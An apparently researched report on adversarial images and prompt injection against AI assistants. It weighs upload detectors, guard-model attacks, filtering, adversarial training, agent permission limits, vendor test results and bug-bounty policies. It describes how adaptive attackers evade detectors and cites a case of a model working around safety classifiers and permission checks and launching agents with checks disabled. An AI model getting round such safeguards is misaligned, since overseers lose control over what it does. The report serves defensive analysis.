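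The choice of model matters even more. The success rate in those experiments ranged from zero on the least vulnerable model to 55.8% on the most vulnerable, which would give between zero and about 1,117 harmful runs. The assumption that a fifth of agents are vulnerable is also generous for this kind of attack. Liu and colleagues tuned each picture to one model, so a fifth of all agents would have to run that model or one similar enough for the picture to work on it too.

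The total could be lower still, because posts move around in a feed and these pictures worked only in one position. If the picture were in that position in one view out of ten, the 406 would fall to about 41, before any loss from compression.

At 1,000 views a day, a picture takes nearly three years to reach a million views. If the share of agents using the vulnerable model were 20% in the first year, 10% in the second and 5% in the third, there would be about 250 harmful runs rather than 406, nearly 60% of them in the first year.

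## Can the platforms that host the files detect them?

A host that blocked adversarial files at upload would protect every assistant that might later process them, including old open models that nobody updates. The best recent detector caught almost every altered picture in its tests, but the attackers in those tests did not try to evade it. On a large platform, even a detector that accurate would probably flag far more ordinary pictures than adversarial ones.

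### What hosts already check

Large hosts commonly check uploads in three ways. Malware scanners look for programs hidden in files and for files built to exploit bugs in the software that opens them. Matching systems compare pictures with lists of known illegal images, mainly of child sexual abuse. Moderators and automatic classifiers look for nudity, violence and other content that breaks the host's rules.

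An adversarial picture normally triggers none of these checks. It is a valid picture with slightly unusual pixel values, and if it is new, it isn't on any list. A moderator sees an ordinary picture, such as a watch or a sunset. If the picture makes an agent write a malicious command, a scanner won't find the command in the file, because the agent writes it only after receiving the picture. Automatic classifiers can misread adversarial pictures just as assistants do, which is how Zhang and colleagues got banned pictures past commercial filters.

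No large platform appears to have said publicly that it scans uploads for computed perturbations. The closest statements come from Google, which announced in June 2025 that it was introducing models to detect malicious instructions in emails, files and other formats. Google's *mitigating prompt injection attacks* explains that these models filter out harmful material when a user asks Gemini about data in Workspace, the company's office software. A Google help page adds that Gemini may leave the malicious content out of its answer or not answer at all. This filtering protects Gemini users, but not someone who opens the same file with another company's assistant.

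Platforms may run security checks they don't announce, since describing a check can help attackers avoid it. But outsiders can't count on a response when they report a problem. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues told xAI, which runs Grok on X, about their attacks, and they say they received no reply.

### Matching known files

Once someone has identified an adversarial file, a host can search for copies by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. An exact hash such as SHA-256 always gives identical files the same 256-bit number, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. Exact hashes cause practically no false alarms. However, websites usually compress the pictures people upload, so a copy downloaded from one site and posted on another will usually have a new hash, even if the attack still works.

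A perceptual hash is the picture equivalent of Amazon's acoustic fingerprints, and should stay nearly the same when a picture looks the same. One simple version works like this:

1. Shrink the picture to a grid of grey cells, nine across and eight down.
2. Compare each cell with its neighbour to the right, and write 1 if the left cell is brighter and 0 if it isn't.
3. Put the results together, which gives 8 × 8 = 64 bits.
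4. Treat two pictures as a match if only a few of their bits differ.

Suppose two neighbouring cells have average brightness 140 and 100, so the bit is 1. Under a perturbation budget of 8/255, an attacker can change each average by at most 8. In the worst case the cells become 132 and 108, and the bit is still 1. Most perturbations raise some pixels and lower others, so the averages usually change by much less than 8.

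A perceptual hash of an altered picture tends to match the harmless original as well as copies of the altered version. This isn't a problem with illegal photographs, because every copy is illegal. But a host that blocked every match for an altered photograph of the moon landing would also block the real photograph. If the attackers took the picture themselves and never posted the original, a perceptual hash could find reposts without this problem.

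A host could use a perceptual hash to find candidates and then compare their pixels with those of the known adversarial file. Compression makes this comparison harder because it can change pixels as much as a small perturbation does. Any hash-based method also needs a known example, and so far most of those come from researchers.

### Looking for the perturbation itself

Other detectors try to recognise adversarial pictures that nobody has identified before. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors for image classifiers. Six did much worse than their makers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use. An attacker who knew exactly how each detector worked could get past all ten.

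One of the ten was a second neural network trained to tell adversarial pictures of handwritten digits from normal ones, which it did with 98% accuracy. Carlini and Wagner then made pictures that fooled both the classifier and the detector every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone. On small colour photographs, this type of detector had to flag 40% of normal pictures to catch 70% of attacks.

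#### The best recent result

*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) reports a much more accurate detector for CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text. Three small networks score the numbers that CLIP computes while processing a picture. If the average score is high enough, a separate test checks the same numbers, and the detector flags the picture only if this test agrees. Adding this test cut false alarms by 62%.

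The detector VoteAlign caught 99.97% of the successful attacks in the main test and wrongly flagged 27 of 100,000 normal pictures. The strongest older detector caught 95.56% and wrongly flagged 89. Against another type of attack, VoteAlign caught more than 99%, while the older detector caught 59%.

These attackers tried only to fool CLIP, so the results don't show how well VoteAlign would detect someone trying to avoid it. VoteAlign also had the advantage of monitoring the same model the attackers targeted, while a host doesn't know which model an uploader is targeting. But the perturbation budget was only 3/255, and the larger changes that most attacks on assistants use may be easier to detect.

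#### Attackers who know the detector

Researchers tested two other detectors against informed attackers. They measured performance as the chance that a detector rates a random adversarial picture as more suspicious than a random normal one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%.

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a perturbation tends to push a picture's internal representation away from those of ordinary pictures. It measures this in several ways, including the average distance to the nearest ordinary pictures and how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. The table shows scores on one collection of photographs, first when the attacker ignored the detector and then when the attacker tried to avoid it.

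| Model under attack | Distance to neighbours | Growth in neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet version | 100.0% → 67.8% | 98.5% → 83.8% |
| CLIP, ViT version | 100.0% → 61.2% | 99.4% → 31.6% |
| ALBEF | 99.8% → 51.4% | 95.0% → 71.8% |
| TCL | 96.1% → 51.3% | 90.9% → 77.2% |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' conclusion that GeoDetect "remains effective even under adaptive attack settings" is fair for only some combinations. On a second collection, the growth measure scored between 84% and 95%. But two of the scores in the table are close to what guessing would produce, and a score of 31.6% means that the detector usually rated the normal picture as more suspicious than the adversarial one. The attackers also didn't know which ordinary pictures the detector would use for comparison, so a better-informed attacker might do better.

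*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that compares each picture with 70 general phrases about things like animals, vehicles and food. It looks for unusual patterns in how well the phrases match, and for patterns that change too much when it shifts or blurs the picture slightly. It scored between 91% and almost 100% against ordinary attacks of the type it had trained on. Its score fell to between 77% and 86% when attackers took the detector into account, which was still better than the four older methods in the same comparison.

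A host can keep its detector secret, so these informed attackers may know more than real attackers would. But real attackers can still test pictures from a private account, as Zhang and colleagues note. If a detector misses 1% of adversarial pictures and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 versions has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The host can make this harder by suspending accounts that repeatedly upload suspicious files.

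#### The host's position

A detector for hosts should work without knowing the attack or the target model. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs only 200 ordinary pictures and no adversarial ones. It uses CLIP to compare each upload with ten phrases, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and checks whether the scores are unusual. Scores for individual phrases clearly separated most attacks from ordinary pictures, but two types of attack designed to make the smallest change needed to fool a model were the hardest to distinguish.

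The phrases may also fit many harmless uploads. Grainy night photographs, heavily compressed memes and filtered portraits could all match "An image that was modified artificially". Krakover and colleagues tested the detector on a standard collection of small photographs and on pictures of road surfaces, which are much less varied than a social media feed.

Detectors can raise many false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Wan and Yang set the alarm threshold for an adapted version of GeoDetect with ordinary photographs, and it then flagged 57% of unaltered satellite images. VoteAlign flagged none of the 2,000 satellite images and five of 2,000 pictures of textures. These are good results, but even with no false alarms among 2,000 pictures, the true rate could still be about 0.15%, or 1.5 million false alarms among a billion pictures.

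### One billion uploads

False alarms matter so much because nearly all uploads are innocent. Suppose that a platform receives one billion pictures, of which 1,000 are adversarial, and that its detector catches 99% of the adversarial pictures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

- Adversarial pictures found: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990
- Innocent pictures flagged: 0.001 × 999,999,000 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one flag in 1,000 would be right. In general, if p is the share of uploads that are adversarial, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

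share of flags that are right = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

The next table compares this detector with one that matches VoteAlign's test results and with a hypothetical one that has a far lower false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Adversarial pictures found | Innocent pictures flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 99.97% detection, 0.027% false alarms | 1,000 | 270,000 | 0.4% |
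| 99% detection, 0.0001% false alarms | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |

To show that a detector's false-alarm rate was below one in a million, researchers would have to run it on about three million normal pictures without a false alarm. Wan and Yang used 100,000, which is a lot for this field.

The figure of 1,000 adversarial pictures is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. Detection would become more useful if attacks became common. If a million of the billion uploads were adversarial, about half of the first detector's flags would be correct.

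Human reviewers could not easily tell false alarms from real attacks. Reviewing a million flags at 30 seconds each would take more than 8,000 hours. A reviewer can confirm that a picture shows nudity by looking at it, but an adversarial picture is meant to look ordinary. The reviewer would have to give it to several assistants and check whether their descriptions matched what a person sees. That might reveal a misperception attack, but an output-forcing picture made for a model the host didn't test would probably pass.

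Even some correct flags would be on pictures that no host should remove, such as those that artists have protected with Glaze or Nightshade.

Computing power is less of an obstacle. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector takes about 30 milliseconds per picture on a data-centre graphics processor. A large platform could afford the 350 or so processors needed to check a billion pictures a day at that speed.

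Hosts could reduce false alarms by checking only the files most likely to reach many agents, such as advertisements, the main photos of popular products and widely viewed posts. If 100 of a million such files were adversarial, the first detector would find 99 and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, which reviewers could manage. Advertisements are the easiest case because a platform can check them before they run, whereas a post may reach many agents before it is popular enough to be checked.

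#### Written instructions

Hosts can extract the text from a picture and search it for written instructions, but this also causes false alarms. When Google searched web pages for phrases typical of prompt injection, most of the matches were harmless, and many came from research papers, educational blog posts and security articles on the subject. Google therefore used the phrase search only to find candidates, which a language model then classified.

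A picture host would have the same problem with screenshots of such articles. It would also need software that can read text as faint or small as the text some assistants follow. If it used a language model to judge the text, that model would have to read any instructions in it without obeying them.

### When the filter is the target

Attackers can also make a safety filter reject something harmless. Many AI services use a separate model, called a guard model, to check each request and block those that break the rules. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered everyday photographs so that guard models would treat them as unsafe. In their scenario, an attacker posts the pictures online, people download them for ordinary purposes, and an AI service then refuses to edit or describe them.

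The researchers tested four open guard models with 200 photographs and ten realistic requests for each, such as changing the colour of a van or reading its logo. The guard models wrongly rejected 70% to 86% of the requests when the photographs had been altered, depending on the model and how much alteration was allowed, compared with at most 0.4% when they had not. The attacker could also choose the category of harm the guard model reported. In one test, a guard model labelled 81% of innocent photographs as violent crime.

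In one test, JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate only from 78% to 71%. But Shi and colleagues had white-box access to each guard model, and pictures made for one model worked on the others only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. They had little reason to make the pictures transfer better, because they imagined a company attacking a competitor's filter without affecting its own. The low transfer rates don't show that a picture designed to affect several filters would fail.

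The study tested filters that protect AI services, not the systems that social media platforms use to remove posts. If an attack like this worked on those systems, the harm could go beyond a refused request, because a platform that acted on every flag automatically might delete innocent pictures or suspend people who shared them in good faith.

### Signed pictures

Another option is to check a file's provenance signature, which records where the file came from, instead of looking for signs of an attack. A camera or editing program computes a hash of the picture and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the picture hasn't changed since. Zhang and colleagues mention that signatures tying a picture to its camera might be a general solution to doubts about authenticity, but they call this hypothetical.

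Signatures would help most when the genuine picture is well known. If a news agency signed its photographs, an attacker who altered one would invalidate its signature, even if the change was too slight to see. A host could then warn people that the copy was not the agency's original.

A missing signature is weak evidence of an attack, because most pictures online are unsigned. Compression and resizing during upload can also invalidate an ordinary signature, because they change the picture's data. Zhang and colleagues cite research on verifying image transformations, which could let a host confirm that a signed picture has been changed only in permitted ways.

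A valid signature doesn't make a picture safe for an assistant. A dishonest seller can add a perturbation to a product photograph and then sign it; the signature would correctly identify the seller, but the perturbation would still work. Someone could also photograph a poster that tells AI agents to do something harmful, and a signing camera would sign the picture like any other. A signature linked to a real person or company would at least help a host trace who made the file, unless the attacker had stolen the key or registered it under a false name.

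## What can the makers of assistants do?

The makers of an assistant can filter pictures before the model receives them, train the model to resist attacks, and limit what the assistant can do afterwards. Filters and training make many attacks less successful, but they often fail against attackers who plan for them. Limits on action can keep a hijacked assistant from doing much damage, but they can't correct a false answer.

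### Filtering the picture

Software can compress, shrink or blur every picture before passing it to the model, and this takes very little computation. Chen and colleagues tested these and other simple defences on their pictures with written instructions, which they had developed against three commercial models. The table shows how often the pictures still produced the harmful tool call.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
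|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Telling the model to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Telling the model to call only tools the user asked for | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Adding a second model's copy of the text, without suspected attacks | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about text found only in the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
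| Adding a full copy of the text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

None of these defences worked on all three models. Halving the resolution nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5 but not on Gemini, while telling the model to call only requested tools nearly stopped it on Gemini but not on GPT-5.5. Halving the resolution can also make small print in a scanned document illegible.

These results may overstate how well the defences work. The researchers didn't adapt the pictures to get past the defences, as a real attacker could. The figures without a defence also include pictures that worked only once during the search, so part of each drop may not be due to the defence.

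Compression did little against misperception pictures, and noise strong enough to stop many WebMirage attacks also spoiled much of the agent's ordinary shopping.

#### Random changes

An attacker can test pictures against a fixed filter in advance, but random changes make this harder. The assistant's software can make several copies of a picture, alter each one at random, give them all to the model and take the most common answer. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 defence of this kind, SmoothVLM, which is meant for attacks confined to one patch of the picture.

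Suppose each altered copy defeats the attack with probability p, independently of the others. With five copies, the chance that most of them defeat it is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

If p is 0.8, this comes to 94%, but if p is 0.4, it is only 32%. Voting therefore helps only when the random changes already defeat the attack more often than not. It also makes the model process every picture five times. Software can easily count votes for a click, but not for a description, because two correct descriptions of a picture rarely use the same words.

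A related tool, JailGuard, raises an alarm if the model's replies to altered copies of an input differ too much. Du and colleagues tested it on 2,185 malicious samples from eight attacks and 948 harmless ones. On average it caught 8% of the malicious samples and flagged 28% of the harmless ones, which is no better than flagging samples at random.

### Training the model

#### Encoders trained on adversarial pictures

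In adversarial training, a developer alters pictures during training and teaches the model to process them correctly anyway. The developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

the average over all pictures x of: max L(θ, x + δ), where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

δ is the perturbation, ε is the perturbation budget and L measures the model's error. For a vision encoder, L can measure how far the perturbation moves the encoder's representation of the picture. The "max" means the developer first searches for the most damaging perturbation within the budget and then adjusts the weights to reduce the damage.

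If each search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computing. Encoders trained this way also tend to be less accurate on ordinary pictures, partly because they learn to ignore fine detail that an attacker could change, even though it helps to tell similar things apart. That is a serious drawback for an assistant that has to read receipts and medicine labels.

Adversarial training also protects only against the kind of change used in training. An encoder that withstands changes of 4/255 per pixel may fail at 16/255. Because the encoder must still be able to read text, the training does nothing against written instructions. It is still the most direct remedy for misperception. Attackers can make recent commercial models misread pictures more often than not, so their developers' current defences are not enough.

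#### Text in pictures as data

Developers can also train models to report text in a picture rather than obey it. The best sign that training helps is how much better Anthropic's models have become at resisting injected instructions while operating a computer screen. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 a single injection attempt on Claude Opus 4.6 worked 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gave a rate of 0.07%, or two successes in 2,800 attempts. The two tests may have used different attacks, but such a large fall is probably due at least in part to better training.

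Letting the model reason before it acts can help too. In the September tests, attacks on Claude Opus 5 while it operated a screen succeeded 0.18% of the time with reasoning and 3.57% without. In coding tests, however, reasoning sometimes made no difference or slightly raised the attacks' success rate.

It is less clear how well such training works against a determined attacker. Chen and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of text attacks in which attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded against every combination of model and defence tested.

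### Checking screenshots

Another approach is to check each screenshot before the agent acts on it. The detector SnapGuard does this in two ways. First, it measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the screen. If g is the change in brightness at a pixel, it computes

φ = mean(g²) − (mean g)²

SnapGuard gives busier screens higher scores and flags any that score below 4,450. Du and colleagues chose that threshold so that this check alone would flag at most 5% of harmless images. Two harmless examples scored 17,360 and 16,822, while two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672.

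Second, SnapGuard extracts the text twice, once from the original screenshot and once after inverting its near-white areas, which can reveal pale text on a white background. It then searches for phrases typical of an attack, such as requests for a password or invitations to follow a link.

Du and colleagues compared SnapGuard with a check by a second model, GPT-4o. The table shows the share of images that each one flagged.

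| Images | SnapGuard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions, browser agents | 82% | 89% |
| Written instructions, computer agents | 81% | 93% |
| Malicious pop-up windows | 70% | 84% |
| Web pages with imperceptible pixel changes | 53% | 0% |
| Altered product pictures, checked directly | 75% | 4% |
| Altered product pictures, checked in screenshots | 13% | 0% |
| Harmless pictures | 4% | 0% |
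| Harmless screenshots | 14% | 0% |

GPT-4o caught most written instructions with no false alarms, but almost none of the computed perturbations. SnapGuard did better on perturbations, except for altered product pictures, the case that matters most for posted files. It flagged 13% of screenshots containing these pictures and 14% of harmless screenshots, so its alarms gave no useful warning of that attack.

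False alarms also add up over a task. If SnapGuard wrongly flags 14% of screenshots, and does so independently, an agent that takes 20 screenshots has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. Checking all 20 would take about 36 seconds with SnapGuard and nearly five minutes with GPT-4o.

Du and colleagues argue that malicious content makes a screen unusually smooth. The malicious pages in the test may instead have been plainer than the harmless ones, in which case their detector, SnapGuard, would do worse on attacks in busy feeds. SnapGuard kept working when the researchers added random noise to the images, but they left testing it against attackers who know how it works for future research.

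A newer model might check answers better than GPT-4o, but the same picture could also fool it. Five models besides ChatGPT described the drug in the altered Roaccutane picture as safe in pregnancy, so using any of them to check ChatGPT's answer would have confirmed the mistake.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Makers can limit what an assistant is able to do, and these limits don't depend on recognising an attack. For example, a shopping agent doesn't need access to the user's email. If its maker leaves that access out, and a picture forces the agent to write an email command, the command will fail. The picture that made OpenClaw overwrite its own notes would also have failed if the agent had been able to read those notes but not change them.

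Such limits need to be built into software that the model can't switch off. Anthropic found rare cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks. In very rare cases it started other agents with the checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. The model was trying to finish the user's task, but an attacker could benefit from the same behaviour.

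A stricter design keeps strangers' content away from any model that can act. Suppose an assistant pays expenses from photographs of receipts. One model reads each photograph but has no tools, and it may return only a date, an amount and a shop from an approved list. A second model makes the payment without receiving the photograph, so an instruction in the picture to email the company's accounts to a stranger can't reach it. But the design suits only tasks whose results fit a fixed form. An agent that has to decide what to do next from whatever is on the screen can't easily work this way.

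The maker can also require the user's approval before the agent sends a message, spends money or deletes a file. In the audio experiments, the model that often asked before sending an email was the one attackers hijacked least often. But frequent requests slow users down, and people may start approving them without reading them. Some users turn the requests off, as in the Gemini CLI demonstration.

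Anthropic has automated part of this job. In its auto mode, "probes" inspect what tools return to the model, and a separate classifier blocks actions that look dangerous. Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

#### Why a false answer gets through

None of these limits stops a misreading from producing a false answer. When someone asks whether the medicine in a photograph is safe during pregnancy, the assistant may not need any tool or permission to answer, and the user has no action to approve. Separating the models doesn't help either, because a model that misreads a receipt returns the wrong amount in the correct format.

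Asking the user to confirm a purchase gives only partial protection. An agent steered to the wrong watch might ask, "Buy this watch for $50?" The question is accurate, and a user who trusted the agent to compare the watches will probably agree. A spending limit caps the loss, but the agent can still choose the wrong watch.

### What developers publish

The Fable 5.1 system card gives one of the most detailed public accounts of how well a model resists prompt injection. Attackers made 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use scenario and ten at each browser scenario. The safeguards were the probes alone in the first three rows of the table and auto mode in the last row.

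| Test | Successful attempts, without → with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without → with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

The probes cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate by more than three quarters, but with 200 attempts the attacker still succeeded in nearly every scenario. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, because real attackers don't know exactly what they are targeting and risk detection when they try repeatedly.

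Another safeguard made the coding results worse. A classifier passes requests that look like misuse for hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All of the stronger attacker's successes came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This may make Fable 5.1 look somewhat safer than it is, since the most dangerous-looking requests were probably the most likely to go to the older model.

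The 0% in the browser test is encouraging but doesn't show that auto mode withstands attackers who know about it. Anthropic's testers developed the attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then reused them.

In a separate test, the security company Gray Swan compared models from several developers using 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. Fable 5.1 was weakest when it operated a graphical screen, where the rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0% in other tool use.

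Scores like these depend heavily on the set of attacks. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 on an earlier version of Gray Swan's test. On the September version, which had 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios, the same model's rate was 4.8%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September, reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test but is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November.

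Other developers had published much less by spring 2026, according to a VentureBeat comparison. OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Meta reported results on one set of 97 agent tasks, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

#### Were pictures part of the tests?

Anthropic's browser tests delivered attacks through screenshots or page text, and in its computer-use tests the model worked with a graphical screen. The results therefore cover some instructions that a model reads visually, but Anthropic gives no separate rate for text inside pictures. It also doesn't mention computed perturbations in the card's section on prompt injection.

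A high score on a prompt injection test doesn't show that a model identifies images correctly. Without extra safeguards, Opus 5 resisted about 98% of the injection attempts in Anthropic's browser test, but in a separate study it misread 75.6% of pictures with computed perturbations.

### Is the remaining risk acceptable?

One position is that nobody has made machine vision robust, so people and software should rely less on what an assistant reports about a stranger's picture. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can prevent injection through images. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

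Makers could give an assistant's answers less authority by having it state what a picture appears to show before it gives advice. A user holding a box of Roaccutane would then notice if the assistant named a prenatal supplement instead. The assistant could also check a product's name and price against the seller's text, or decline to be the final judge of whether a mushroom is edible. These measures would make it slower or less useful, even for the great majority of pictures, which are harmless.

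The other position is that imperfect defenses can together make the risk small enough to accept. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem", but said it was aiming for agents that could handle high-value tasks without significant risk from it. It argues for auto mode on the grounds that an attack has to get past both the probes and the action classifier. If 20% of attacks get past the probes and 10% get past the classifier, only 2% get past both, provided that the two fail independently. If every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the probes, 10% get past both.

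For agents, the second position is fairly convincing. Developers have tested their layers of defense mainly against written instructions, but limits on an agent's actions should also work against computed perturbations, because a command to email private files is equally suspicious whatever made the model write it. The risk is easiest to accept when an agent has narrow permissions and its actions can be undone.

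Layers of defense protect an assistant's answers much less than its actions, because a false description of a picture contains no suspicious action to block. Asking users to be more careful also has limits. A blind person who asks an assistant to describe a picture can't look at it to check the answer.

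## Who is responsible for putting it right?

Five parties can do something about an adversarial file: the person who uploads it, the site that hosts it, the developer of the model, the company that builds the model into an assistant, and the user. Each knows different things and controls a different part of the problem.

| Party | Can know | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader | Whether the picture has a hidden purpose, unless it is a repost | Their own copy |
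| Host | Who uploaded the file and how many accounts viewed it | Copies on its own service, and the uploader's account |
| Model developer | How its model reads the picture, once someone supplies it | The model, apart from open copies that people have already downloaded |
| Company deploying the assistant | What the agent captured and did, if it keeps records | The agent's permissions, picture processing and requests for approval |
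| User | What they asked for and what they got | Whether to approve, check or undo an action |

The party with the evidence often can't act on it. The company that deployed the agent may have a screenshot of the picture but can't delete the post, and the host, which can, never learns what the agent did after capturing the picture.

### Why ordinary vulnerability handling fits badly

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the maker privately and agrees to stay silent for a period called an embargo. The maker corrects the code, releases a new version and tells users to update. In a typical case reported by SC Media, the security company Tracebit told Google on June 27, 2025 about a flaw in Gemini CLI that let an attacker run commands and send out data without the user seeing. Google released a fixed version 28 days later.

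Google could do that because the flaw was in the program around the model, where an engineer could find and change it. When a vision encoder mistakes an acne medicine for a prenatal supplement, the mistake comes from a very large number of weights acting together rather than a faulty line of code. Retraining the model on one picture may do nothing to stop the next from fooling it. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a defence that stopped 95% of attempts would not be a complete patch, because attackers could keep trying new versions.

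The number of affected products is another difficulty. The altered picture of Roaccutane fooled models from five companies. A researcher who wanted to warn everyone would have to contact all five, and then every business whose product runs on one of their models. If they all had to be ready before publication, the researcher would have to wait for the slowest one.

An update also doesn't protect people who still run an older open model, and it doesn't remove copies of the picture from other sites or from agents' memories.

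### How companies have answered

Zhang and colleagues reported their misperception attacks to xAI on 3 February 2026, through the company's public channel for security reports. They chose xAI because Grok on X was the most prominent assistant affected, and they offered to wait two months before publishing. They had received no reply when they published the paper in May.

This should have been one of the easier cases, because X and Grok belong to the same group, which could have removed the pictures, changed the assistant and controlled how its replies spread. Zhang and colleagues suggest that platforms limit the reach of AI verdicts, label them as possibly manipulated, and help spread corrections when a verdict turns out to be false, none of which requires a more robust model. The embargo probably mattered less than usual, since the attack used techniques that researchers had published about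 a decade earlier.

Google has declined to act on at least one report of hidden instructions. The security company FireTail found that Gemini would follow text written in characters that people can't see. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that acting on it would not make users less prone to such attacks. Grok and DeepSeek had the same weakness, but ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack, so developers can apparently defend against it. This case concerned text, and Google might judge an attack hidden in an image differently.

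Responsibility for fixing the image-scaling attack is harder to assign to one company. Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on Google products and the assistant Genspark, and believes it affects many other systems. Products shrink pictures in different ways, so each company would have to check its own software. The Trail of Bits report mentions no reply from Google. Trail of Bits advises companies to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can start a sensitive action.

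The best response came from the unnamed social media platform that confirmed the problem with HDR photographs, a problem that a fairly simple check can detect. Companies may respond better when the researcher can tell them exactly what to change, though a handful of cases can't establish a pattern.

### What bug bounties accept

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and that 36% had no public channel for reporting them. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI problems in their disclosure policies.

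Adversarial examples were in scope in 80% of cases, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 17% for hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). The 80% can apply only to companies that mention AI, so at most about 38 of the 264 companies clearly accept reports of adversarial examples. A misperception attack could also be reported in the wrong category, because someone who notices that an assistant has misidentified a mushroom, but doesn't know about the perturbation, would probably report a hallucination.

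Companies that develop models were much better prepared than the rest. Only 8% had no reporting channel, and 48% mentioned AI problems. Many companies that build applications on other firms' models had policies that never mentioned AI, even though they often decide what an agent may do.

#### The large developers' rules

Google (2023) gave adversarial perturbations their own category in its bug bounty rules. A report qualified if an attacker could reliably make a security control misclassify something and exploit the mistake. Reports of wrong output with no convincing path to harming Google or a user did not qualify.

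Google opened a separate bug bounty programme for AI in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections were outside its scope, but OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* listed some that qualify, such as one that makes Google Home unlock a door. Both can be true if Google pays for injections that cause a harmful action and treats those that only change the model's words as a content issue.

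Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced a scale for ranking vulnerability reports, which lists adversarial examples as "input perturbation". Microsoft rates such a flaw critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data or take privileged actions without the user doing anything, and important if the user has to click something. If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft calls the flaw a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately.

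On that scale, a wallpaper that made an agent send out private files would be critical, while a picture that made an assistant recommend a dangerous medicine would be a content issue. The scale ranks damage to accounts and data well, but it has no level for harm to a person who acts on a false answer. That is odd for pictures, because the computed attacks that work best on commercial models are those that make the model misperceive an image.

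In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty that accepts attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent at least 50% of the time. The announcement does not mention altered images. The threshold filters out attacks that succeed only by chance, but it would also exclude a posted picture that hijacks one agent in five, however many agents encounter it.

OpenAI may also reward reports of other flaws that lead directly to harm, if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A researcher who reports that a model misreads altered photographs usually can't suggest any.

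#### Identifiers

Security teams track flaws by CVE number, which normally refers to a particular flaw in particular products. A prompt injection can receive one, and in 2025 Microsoft issued one for EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email make its Copilot assistant leak data. There appears to be no public CVE number for a computed adversarial image aimed at an assistant. Such an image would be hard to record this way anyway, because the affected products change with every model release and no version marks the end of the problem. Without a shared identifier, two companies that receive the same image may never learn they have the same problem.

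### What the law requires

#### The EU's AI Act

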